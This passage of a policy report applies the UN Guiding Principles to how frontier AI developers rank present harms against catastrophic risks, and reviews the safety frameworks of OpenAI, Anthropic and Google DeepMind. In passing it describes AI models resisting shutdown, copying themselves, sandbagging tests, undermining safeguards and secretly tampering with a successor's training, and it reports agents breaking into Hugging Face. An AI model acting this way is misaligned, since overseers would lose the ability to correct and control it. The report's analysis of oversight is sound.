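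Companies also have to measure success differently for actual harms and potential ones. A company learns about actual harms partly through complaints, so it needs a channel that people who have never been its customers can also use. In its Interpretive Guide, the United Nations human rights office warns that complaints may fall because the company has solved the problem or because people have stopped trusting the channel. A pandemic that hasn't happened produces no complaints, so a company has to judge its prevention work by tests, drills and near misses.

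The first question on the UN human rights office's checklist for Principle 24 is whether the company needs to carry out its responses one after another or can do them in parallel. A large developer can usually work on preventing new harm and remedying existing harm at the same time, ranking the items within each. Some harms, such as sexual deepfakes, need both, because engineers have to stop the model from making new images while other staff help people remove the old ones.

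A developer's responsibility for remedying a harm depends on its part in causing it. BSR gives the example of criminals who manipulate a chatbot into producing disinformation despite its robust protections. BSR treats the developer as linked to the harm through its product, so the developer should use its influence to address the harm but need not provide the remedy itself. If the developer knew or should have known of the danger and did nothing, it may have contributed to the harm, in which case it should help provide a remedy.

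The two kinds of work still compete for some resources. Only a few engineers may be able to retrain the model, the directors have limited time, and a release can have only one date. The company needs a single ranking across both kinds of work for these resources, but not for its whole budget.

Preventive measures can also hurt people today. BSR notes that safety restrictions may stop users from getting information they need. A filter that refused every question about viruses would block nursing students as well as attackers. BSR's method for such conflicts, called counterbalancing, borrows from the reasoning of human rights courts. The developer asks whether the restriction has a legitimate aim, whether it is necessary, whether a less intrusive one would work, and whether it discriminates. It also looks for another way to uphold the right it restricts. For the virus filter, the developer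 might therefore block detailed laboratory instructions, leave general medical information open, and give vetted researchers wider access.

### When a risk becomes a compliance issue

Under Principle 23, a company should treat the risk of causing or contributing to gross human rights abuses as a matter of legal compliance wherever it operates, regardless of how it ranks its risks. The UN human rights office advises companies to handle this risk like the risk of involvement in a serious crime, even if it is unclear that a court would hold them liable. In most companies, this would move the decision from a product team to lawyers and directors, who can't put off compliance because money is short in a given quarter. According to the official commentary, directors may also face individual liability for acts that amount to gross abuses.

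Ruggie widened this rule while he was drafting it. According to Backer, under the 2010 version companies were to treat the risk of "international crimes" "as though it were" a compliance issue. He later replaced international crimes with gross human rights abuses and dropped "as though". The Rome Statute, the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court, defines international crimes, but gross abuses have no agreed definition. The final rule therefore covers more conduct, but its limits are less certain.

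The best argument for applying it to catastrophic misuse comes from one of the office's own examples, in which companies faced charges of complicity for allegedly supplying chemicals that another party used to commit genocide. A model that gives working instructions for a weapon resembles those chemicals. If a state or an organised group used the weapon in a widespread attack on civilians, the attack could be a crime against humanity.

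Under the usual legal standard, someone aids a crime by knowingly giving practical help or encouragement that has a substantial effect on it. A developer with millions of customers generally doesn't know which of them is planning a murder, and knowing that one of them might be is probably not enough for a conviction. Principle 23 is broader because it concerns the risk of contributing, and the office tells companies to follow it whatever the local law. On a fair reading, it covers a developer that releases a model without safeguards even though its own tests show that the model gives real help with a mass-casualty weapon.

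The case is weaker for a lone attacker, since governments or organised groups commit most of the abuses on the office's list. It is weakest for loss of control, which can cause harm that nobody intended. Even the office's wider category of "grave and systematic" violations would include a single accident, however large, only on a very loose reading of "systematic". Severity and the delay rule under Principle 24 are much better reasons to put loss of control first.

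The compliance rule applies equally to present and future harms. A hiring tool that discriminates systematically should also be treated as a legal compliance issue. So may a contract to supply AI to security forces in a war zone, because the office considers the risk of involvement in gross abuse perhaps greatest in conflict areas.

### The dispute over attention

In May 2023, more than 350 AI professionals, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed a statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Eliza Campbell and Michael Kleinman of Amnesty International replied in an Al Jazeera opinion piece. They saw a "brutal double irony" in the statement, because the signatories had created the technology they were warning about and their companies had the power to prevent it from doing harm. Campbell and Kleinman called on developers to begin human rights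 due diligence immediately and to consult marginalised communities. They did not claim that the warning drew effort away from people whom AI was already hurting.

Other critics do claim this, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects several versions. A *Nature* editorial argued that talk of doomsday helps technology companies by encouraging investment and weakening calls for regulation, and lets a narrow group of executives dominate the debate. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, called the warnings a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted attention on known problems such as misinformation, bias and loss of privacy.

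Some of the criticism concerns whose suffering counts. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* objects that wealthy groups in the global North try to reduce future suffering while ignoring actual suffering elsewhere, and points to the misinformation that had spread in Kenya before large language models arrived. It questions why existential risk should rank as the most important risk, though it doesn't dismiss it. It also reports a more moderate position from the UK House of Lords, which found that fears of extinction were exaggerated and could distract policymakers, but did not rule out a catastrophe.

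Swoboda and colleagues break the complaint that talk of existential risk distracts from AI's present harms into two premises. The first is that such talk increases hype and investment, gives executives control of the debate, and moves companies' and politicians' attention to future problems. The second is that, if it has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does now. They find little evidence for the claim about investment. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in one year to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the increase. More money could also pay for work on both present and future harms. As for executives' control of the debate, many signatories of the 2023 statement were academics, politicians and others without the executives' financial interests.

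This weakens the general argument but doesn't rule out distraction, because having little evidence that executives benefit doesn't show that they don't. Uuk also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, so readers have reason to check the reasoning as carefully as they would an executive's.

One reply to the critics is that the same controls often serve both groups. Access logs can help investigators find people who make fake sexual images or seek help with a pathogen. The ability to withdraw a faulty model quickly is useful after a wave of harmful medical advice or a dangerous escape. Independent audits and protection for employees who report problems also work for both. But some controls serve only one group. A test for racial bias doesn't show whether an agent will obey a shutdown command, and a biological safeguard doesn't help a rejected job applicant.

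The harms may also be connected. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the damage AI already does to society and politics could worsen other existential risks. For example, people who no longer trusted health officials because of AI-generated falsehoods might ignore instructions during an epidemic. Countering those falsehoods would then help prevent a catastrophe.

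Another reply is that, under the Guiding Principles, the people a catastrophe would kill are rights-holders too, and they include today's victims. A developer that foresaw mass death and did nothing because it was busy with complaints would have failed them. This is a good reason not to put off work on catastrophes, but it doesn't justify neglecting complaints to do that work.

### What the survey experiments found

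In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the critics' claim. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

Participants saw five news headlines with short introductions, all on one subject: AI's existential risks, its immediate risks, or its benefits. A control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

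The table shows the effect of the existential headlines. The P values are adjusted for the many comparisons, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as significant.

| What participants rated | Study | Change in rating | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | 1 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| The same | 3 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | 1 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
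| The same | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| The same | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| The same | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing existential harm. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, the ratings for those harms would have fallen. Only one rating fell, in the second study, and the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger third study did not reproduce it. Based on the unadjusted P value of 0.45, the true effect on perceived impact in that study probably lies between a fall of about 0.2 and a rise of about 0.4 on a ten-point scale. A large distraction effect therefore looks unlikely, at least immediately after reading. Participants in every group also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones,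 and AI more capable of causing them.

In the University of Zurich's announcement of the results, Gilardi said that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes too far in taking the experiments to show that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Participants could give both kinds of harm a ten, but a company has to divide a limited staff budget between them. The first two studies did ask participants to rank risks, but the article tests the distraction claim mainly on the separate ratings. Reading five headlines once is also very different from following years of news coverage.

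The critics' more serious worry is about institutions. A parliament might hold ten hearings on extinction and none on welfare algorithms, even if every voter cared equally about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments are evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but says that questions about funding, expertise, political agendas and regulators' attention remain open. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

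Public campaigns about extinction may not draw attention away from present harms as critics fear. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They also argue that concern rises more when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, campaigners who want public pressure on developers have a practical reason to talk about present harms. Concern about extinction could still divert money from present harms inside companies and governments, where a few convinced people can redirect a budget without public mobilisation.

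A developer could supply some of the missing evidence by publishing how many staff worked on remediation and on present harms, and how long victims waited for a response, before and after it set up a team for catastrophic risks. If those staff numbers fell and the waits grew longer, the critics would have a strong case against that company, whatever the public thought about AI.

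## Checking how frontier developers choose their priority risks

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, a document that names dangerous capabilities and sets out the safeguards the company will apply once a model acquires them. Outsiders can therefore see which dangers each developer has promised to prepare for, though they can rarely see how it divides its staff between present harms and future catastrophes.

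None of the three companies wrote its framework as a human rights assessment, so a framework isn't defective for not mentioning Principle 24. A reviewer has to judge whether the company as a whole puts the gravest harms first, and its framework is good evidence of how it treats the catastrophic ones.

### OpenAI's five criteria

In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company gives its closest attention to three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means a system's ability to speed up AI research, including research on itself. OpenAI tests for these capabilities whenever it releases a model that the framework covers. A capability becomes a Tracked Category only if the risk it creates meets all five of these criteria:

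| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Scale | Scope | Irremediability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify a causal pathway to severe harm | No match | No match | No match |
| Measurable | Tests can closely track the potential for that harm | No match | No match | No match |
| Severe | Thousands of people die or suffer grave injury, or economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars | Matches "death or grave injury" | Matches "thousands" | No match |
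| Net new | Nobody could cause the harm with the tools of about 2021, at that scale or cost or with that kind of attacker | No match | No match | No match |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can remedy it | No match | No match | Matches the second half |

OpenAI based these criteria partly on Meta's safety framework and not on the Guiding Principles, so the agreement on irremediability is notable. Even that agreement is loose, because a harm meets OpenAI's fifth criterion if it is either sudden or beyond remedy. A sudden harm therefore qualifies even if the company could fully repair it.

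The larger difference is that the Interpretive Guide counts an impact as severe if it meets one criterion, whereas OpenAI requires a risk to meet all five of its criteria. OpenAI's approach therefore excludes grave harm to a small group, as well as repairable harm that builds up slowly across a whole country.

"Plausible" is the easiest of the unmatched criteria to defend. It resembles the pathway test for deciding which scenarios an assessor should list, and it excludes merely imagined dangers.

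The "measurable" criterion has no basis in Principle 24, since a harm is no less severe because a company can't test for it. The criterion also gives companies a reason not to develop tests, because they don't have to track a danger they can't measure. OpenAI does need measurements to know when a model has crossed a threshold, but under the Guiding Principles measurement belongs to a later step. Principle 20 calls for companies to track how well their response works, using both qualitative and quantitative indicators.

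The "net new" criterion has no basis in Principle 24 either. A car maker whose brakes fail isn't excused because other cars had bad brakes in 2021. The criterion reflects a sensible idea, that a company should answer for what its product adds, but a model can add a great deal to an old harm. OpenAI's wording partly allows for this, since a familiar crime may count as new if AI makes it much cheaper or lets less skilled people commit it.

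The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the framework applies only to specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong. His complaint is fair for the Tracked Categories, but OpenAI also has "Research Categories" for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm without meeting all the criteria for tracking. These include acting for long periods without human direction, copying itself and resisting shutdown, undermining safeguards, and deliberately doing badly in tests. OpenAI attaches some duties to this group. For example, if a model reaches the "High" threshold in any Tracked Category and can act for long periods without human direction, OpenAI must produce a report on safeguards against the model itself.

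### The criteria applied to six issues

The imaginary developer's six issues show how much the method of selection matters. The ranks below are those from severity-first ranking.

| Issue | Rank by severity | Result under OpenAI's five criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 1st | Mostly a Research Category, because the tests are immature |
| Biological attack | 2nd | Tracked |
| Self-harm linked to chatbots | 3rd | Fails "severe": 100 deaths are too few |
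| Sexual deepfakes | 4th | Arguable |
| Discriminatory hiring tools | 5th | Fails "severe" and probably "net new" |
| Lost livelihoods | 6th | Fails "severe": 100,000 people losing $50,000 a year for five years comes to $25 billion |

Only the biological attack clearly meets OpenAI's criteria for a Tracked Category. Loss of control, which would do the most harm, is covered mainly under self-improvement, because OpenAI recognises that very fast AI research could advance faster than humans can oversee it. Self-harm linked to chatbots was in the top three under every ranking rule, but it does not meet OpenAI's criteria because its victims number in the hundreds.

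A developer could argue that sexual deepfakes meet all five criteria or that they don't, depending on whether it wanted to track them. Fifty thousand victims are enough if lasting psychological injury counts as "grave". The harm is immediate, and a developer can easily test whether its model makes such images. People made fake sexual images before 2021, but it took more effort.

OpenAI states that its other safety work covers many harms that are less severe, and that it set a high bar for the Tracked Categories so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. That aim is close to the purpose of Principle 24. A reviewer should therefore look for that other work before concluding that OpenAI has neglected the other five issues.

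### What OpenAI changed in 2026

The framework of April 2025 narrowed OpenAI's list. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported for *Fortune* that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. A year later, manipulation came back in another document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union, and it covers four risks:

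- cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections
- loss of control

On publishing it on 28 May, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of three of the four risks but not of manipulation, for which its methods are still early. It argues that companies can often deal with manipulation better by monitoring a model after release than by testing it beforehand. That may well be right, but the argument is about how to reduce the harm and has no bearing on how severe it would be. OpenAI also calls its levels for loss of control exploratory, except those for self-improvement.

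The Preparedness Framework is due for replacement. On 18 August, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current one. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was under way. By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It does not appear to have published new criteria for selecting risks, so the 2025 criteria are still the ones to assess.

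In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced on 1 September that its Astra model was the first to reach the 2025 "Critical" threshold in cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

Under the framework, OpenAI must in this case halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, but it continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls. Its two announcements describe those controls in detail but don't give the date on which it settled the Critical standard. A reviewer would need that date to check whether OpenAI had kept its own rule.

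The episode also shows how much it matters whether a risk is on the tracked list. OpenAI delayed a flagship product and estimated that its new monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. No comparable rule could stop a training run because of a harm outside the list.

### Anthropic's choice of catastrophic risks

Anthropic sets no criteria like OpenAI's. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, the company defines catastrophic risks as those of "the most severe potential harms from advanced AI". Its examples are existential threats and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. It then names capabilities that call for stronger safeguards:

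- helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons
- replacing the rare experts needed to develop new ones, with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19
- sabotage by a misaligned AI system that people rely on in high-stakes settings
- automating or dramatically speeding up research in fields such as weapons and AI itself

"Most severe" is a comparison, so this definition is closer to Principle 24 than a fixed number of deaths would be. But Anthropic doesn't publish the harms it considered and ranked lower. It leaves other concerns to its Usage Policy, the rules for what customers may do with its models, and to its research on societal impacts. A reader can't tell how it weighed, say, suicides linked to chatbots against weapons.

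Anthropic's entry on sabotage covers acts that would lead to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". A model might, for instance, secretly tamper with the training of its successor. This might hurt nobody at the time, but people would lose the chance to prevent the later harm, which is a good reason to act early under the delay rule in Principle 24.

Two other parts of the policy fit the Guiding Principles badly, and the first is its treatment of benefits. Anthropic aims for its models' benefits to the world to outweigh their negative effects, and its Risk Reports are to explain whether the benefits justify the risks. Under the Guiding Principles, a company may weigh conflicting rights against each other but may not offset harms with benefits, so a reviewer should check which of these Anthropic has done in each Risk Report.

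The second is its treatment of competitors. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that under the original policy, Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

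This is a serious argument about consequences, but a company must still do its part even if acting alone would achieve little, as the Dutch appeal court held in the Shell case. Anthropic plans to keep its existing protections against weapons misuse whatever others do, and it has made some further commitments that depend on competitors doing the same. If it drops a safeguard because of competition, a reviewer should ask for evidence that keeping the safeguard would have left people worse off.

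Anthropic has gone further on outside checks. According to Anthropic's record of changes, version 3.2 lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission, request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers.

### Google DeepMind's approach

Google DeepMind (2025) describes its Frontier Safety Framework as "designed to address risks in proportion to their severity", the closest any of the three comes to the language of the Guiding Principles. The company identifies foreseeable routes to severe harm, then determines what capabilities a model would need to make each one possible. It calls these thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and they cover weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, the acceleration of AI research, and models that might resist human control.

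In the September 2025 revision, Google DeepMind sharpened the definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance, and explained how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. On 17 April 2026, it added Tracked Capability Levels in some of these fields. It also applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, so a harm below that level can still get attention.

Outsiders can't yet check Google DeepMind's promise to act "in proportion to severity". They would need to know which harms it compared, how it graded them and how much effort each received.

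OpenAI offers a small example of how such a comparison could work. It tracks biological and chemical threats together but gives priority to testing for the biological ones, because they could do more harm. This is the kind of prioritization Principle 24 describes, in which a company acts first on the harm it judges to be worse.

### Thresholds in deaths and dollars

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they had adequately reduced it. Legislators have since set thresholds too. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons assistance, certain crimes the model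 commits without supervision, or the model's escape from control. New York's RAISE Act first set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, but the legislature later amended the act to bring it closer to California's.

A company needs a threshold to know when to stop, and a ranking to know what to work on next. A threshold is harder to manipulate, since adding or removing other harms on the list doesn't change it. Problems arise when a company uses a threshold in place of a ranking.

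OpenAI now has two thresholds, one in its legal framework at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, and one in its Preparedness Framework at "thousands" of people. An accident that killed 500 people would be well above the first and below the second. The company cannot use either threshold to decide whether to prevent that accident before one that would kill 5,000, or before a harm that kills nobody but ruins many lives.

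California's "single incident" condition excludes deaths that accumulate across separate incidents. If 100 people killed themselves over five years after a chatbot encouraged them to, the deaths would be twice the threshold but would not count, because each would be a separate incident. The Guiding Principles have no such condition. OpenAI's legal framework says that its definition "includes" single incidents above the threshold, so it could also count deaths that accumulate.

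Dollar thresholds have a different bias, because they give less weight to harm to poor people. Suppose 100 million people who live on $1,000 a year each lost a year's income. The total loss would be $100 billion, which is below OpenAI's threshold of "hundreds of billions", so the disaster would qualify only if thousands of people also died or fell gravely ill. A storm that flooded a few rich cities could pass the same dollar threshold even if most residents were insured. Under the Guiding Principles, the first disaster is clearly worse because each victim suffers far more.

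OpenAI considers both the size and the probability of a harm when deciding what risk to accept. A reviewer should check that a low probability alone has not moved a very severe risk down the list. OpenAI has erred on the side of caution in one respect, by treating models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had.

### The EU's list of systemic risks

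The EU's AI Act defines a "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. It must significantly affect the European market, either because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through the products that other companies build on the models.

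A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet the Act's requirements. Signing is voluntary, but developers that sign must always assess four risks, the same four that OpenAI lists in its legal framework. They must also look for others, including risks to fundamental rights, and consider features such as how fast a harm would spread and whether anyone could reverse it.

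Fundamental rights had a stronger position in the early drafts. The late 2024 drafts required every signatory to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. In March 2025, the third draft moved it to a list of risks that developers could choose to consider. Civil society groups objected, as did members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act. They argued that the Act names fundamental rights in its definition of systemic risk, so the drafters had no authority to make them optional.

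The main reply also relies on the definition of systemic risk, which covers only risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. Discrimination doesn't fit because a simple program can treat job applicants as unfairly as a frontier model can. The Act has separate rules for AI systems in high-risk uses such as hiring, where an assessor can see who is applying and what the employer does with the result. On this view, the Code leaves discrimination to the people applying those rules because they are best placed to prevent it.

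This is a good argument about many hiring tools, but it doesn't cover every harm to rights. If thousands of employers build their tools on one model, the same bias can shut the same people out of jobs at all of them, and the model's developer may be the only one able to correct it. The final version of the Code requires developers to consider risks to fundamental rights, but allows them to conclude that none of these risks is systemic.

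OpenAI says it chose its priority risks through a wide-ranging assessment that drew on research, independent experts, industry bodies and governments. It selected only the four risks that the Code already required. OpenAI may have had good reasons for not adding others, but it doesn't list the risks it rejected, so outsiders can't check those reasons.

The Code's list and the severity criteria also lead to different priorities. Loss of control is on the list however likely a developer thinks it is, which agrees with the low-probability rule, but discrimination is included only if the developer adds it. A company could follow the Code in full and still fall short of Principle 24, because the Code is not meant to rank all of a company's human rights impacts.

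### Human rights policies and salient issues

Companies with longer experience of the Guiding Principles keep a different kind of list. Microsoft's human rights statement commits it to the Guiding Principles, and the company published a report on its salient human rights issues in 2017. Google has made a similar commitment. Meta published a set of salient risks in 2023, organised by rights such as privacy, freedom of expression and security of the person.

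All three also have frameworks for frontier AI. Microsoft's covers weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy. The same company can therefore describe its worst dangers in terms of rights and the people who hold them in one document, and in terms of capabilities and thresholds in another. Neither approach is wrong, but a reader can't tell from comparing the documents whether Microsoft would protect a journalist's privacy before or after reducing the risk of a rogue agent.

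OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have published salient-issue lists. Their usage rules prohibit many harms to people, including harassment and fraud, but do not rank them. The rules also concern what customers do, so they leave out harms such as psychological injury to the workers who label training data.

No frontier developer is known to have published a single list that ranks catastrophic risks alongside the harms its products already cause. Where a company covers both, the public documents suggest that it keeps two separate lists and probably has two groups of staff working on them. The documents don't show whether those groups share their findings, and a company might have an unpublished combined ranking.

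The lack of a combined list matters most when work on the two lists competes for the same engineers, computing power or release date. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group oversees the Preparedness Framework, and the company's leadership can accept or reject its recommendations. The framework does not specify who would choose between work on its own risks and repairing a present harm if both needed the same people.

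Consultation with affected people is the other large gap. OpenAI lists academics, specialists, industry bodies and governments among those it draws on when deciding where to focus, but no patients, workers, job applicants or organisations that represent them. Anthropic wants its outside reviewers to be expert and disinterested, but expert review doesn't replace the consultation that Principle 18 calls for.

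### Checks for an outside reviewer

A reviewer with access to the company's documents and staff can learn a good deal from seven checks:

1. **Put the lists together.** Ask for the safety framework, any salient-issue list and the records of harms that users have reported. If two items need the same staff, computing power or release date, ask who decides between them and on what grounds.
2. **Find out why each harm is missing.** Take a severe harm that the safety framework omits and ask which criterion excluded it. If the only answer is that the harm is old or hard to measure, the company should show where else it is dealing with it.
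3. **Look just below the threshold.** Add up deaths and injuries that happened in separate incidents, and look for grave harm to small groups and to people with little money to lose.
4. **Test the reasons for a low rank.** Low probability alone is not enough for a severe harm, and neither are the product's benefits or the conduct of competitors.
5. **Ask who took part.** The company should be able to name the affected groups or representatives it consulted, and at least one decision that changed as a result.
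6. **Compare versions.** When a risk disappears from a new edition, as manipulation did at OpenAI in 2025, ask whether the danger fell or the criteria changed.
7. **Follow one decision from start to finish.** Choose a model that crossed a threshold and one serious complaint about a present harm. For each, compare what the company had promised with what it did, how long it took and what it spent.
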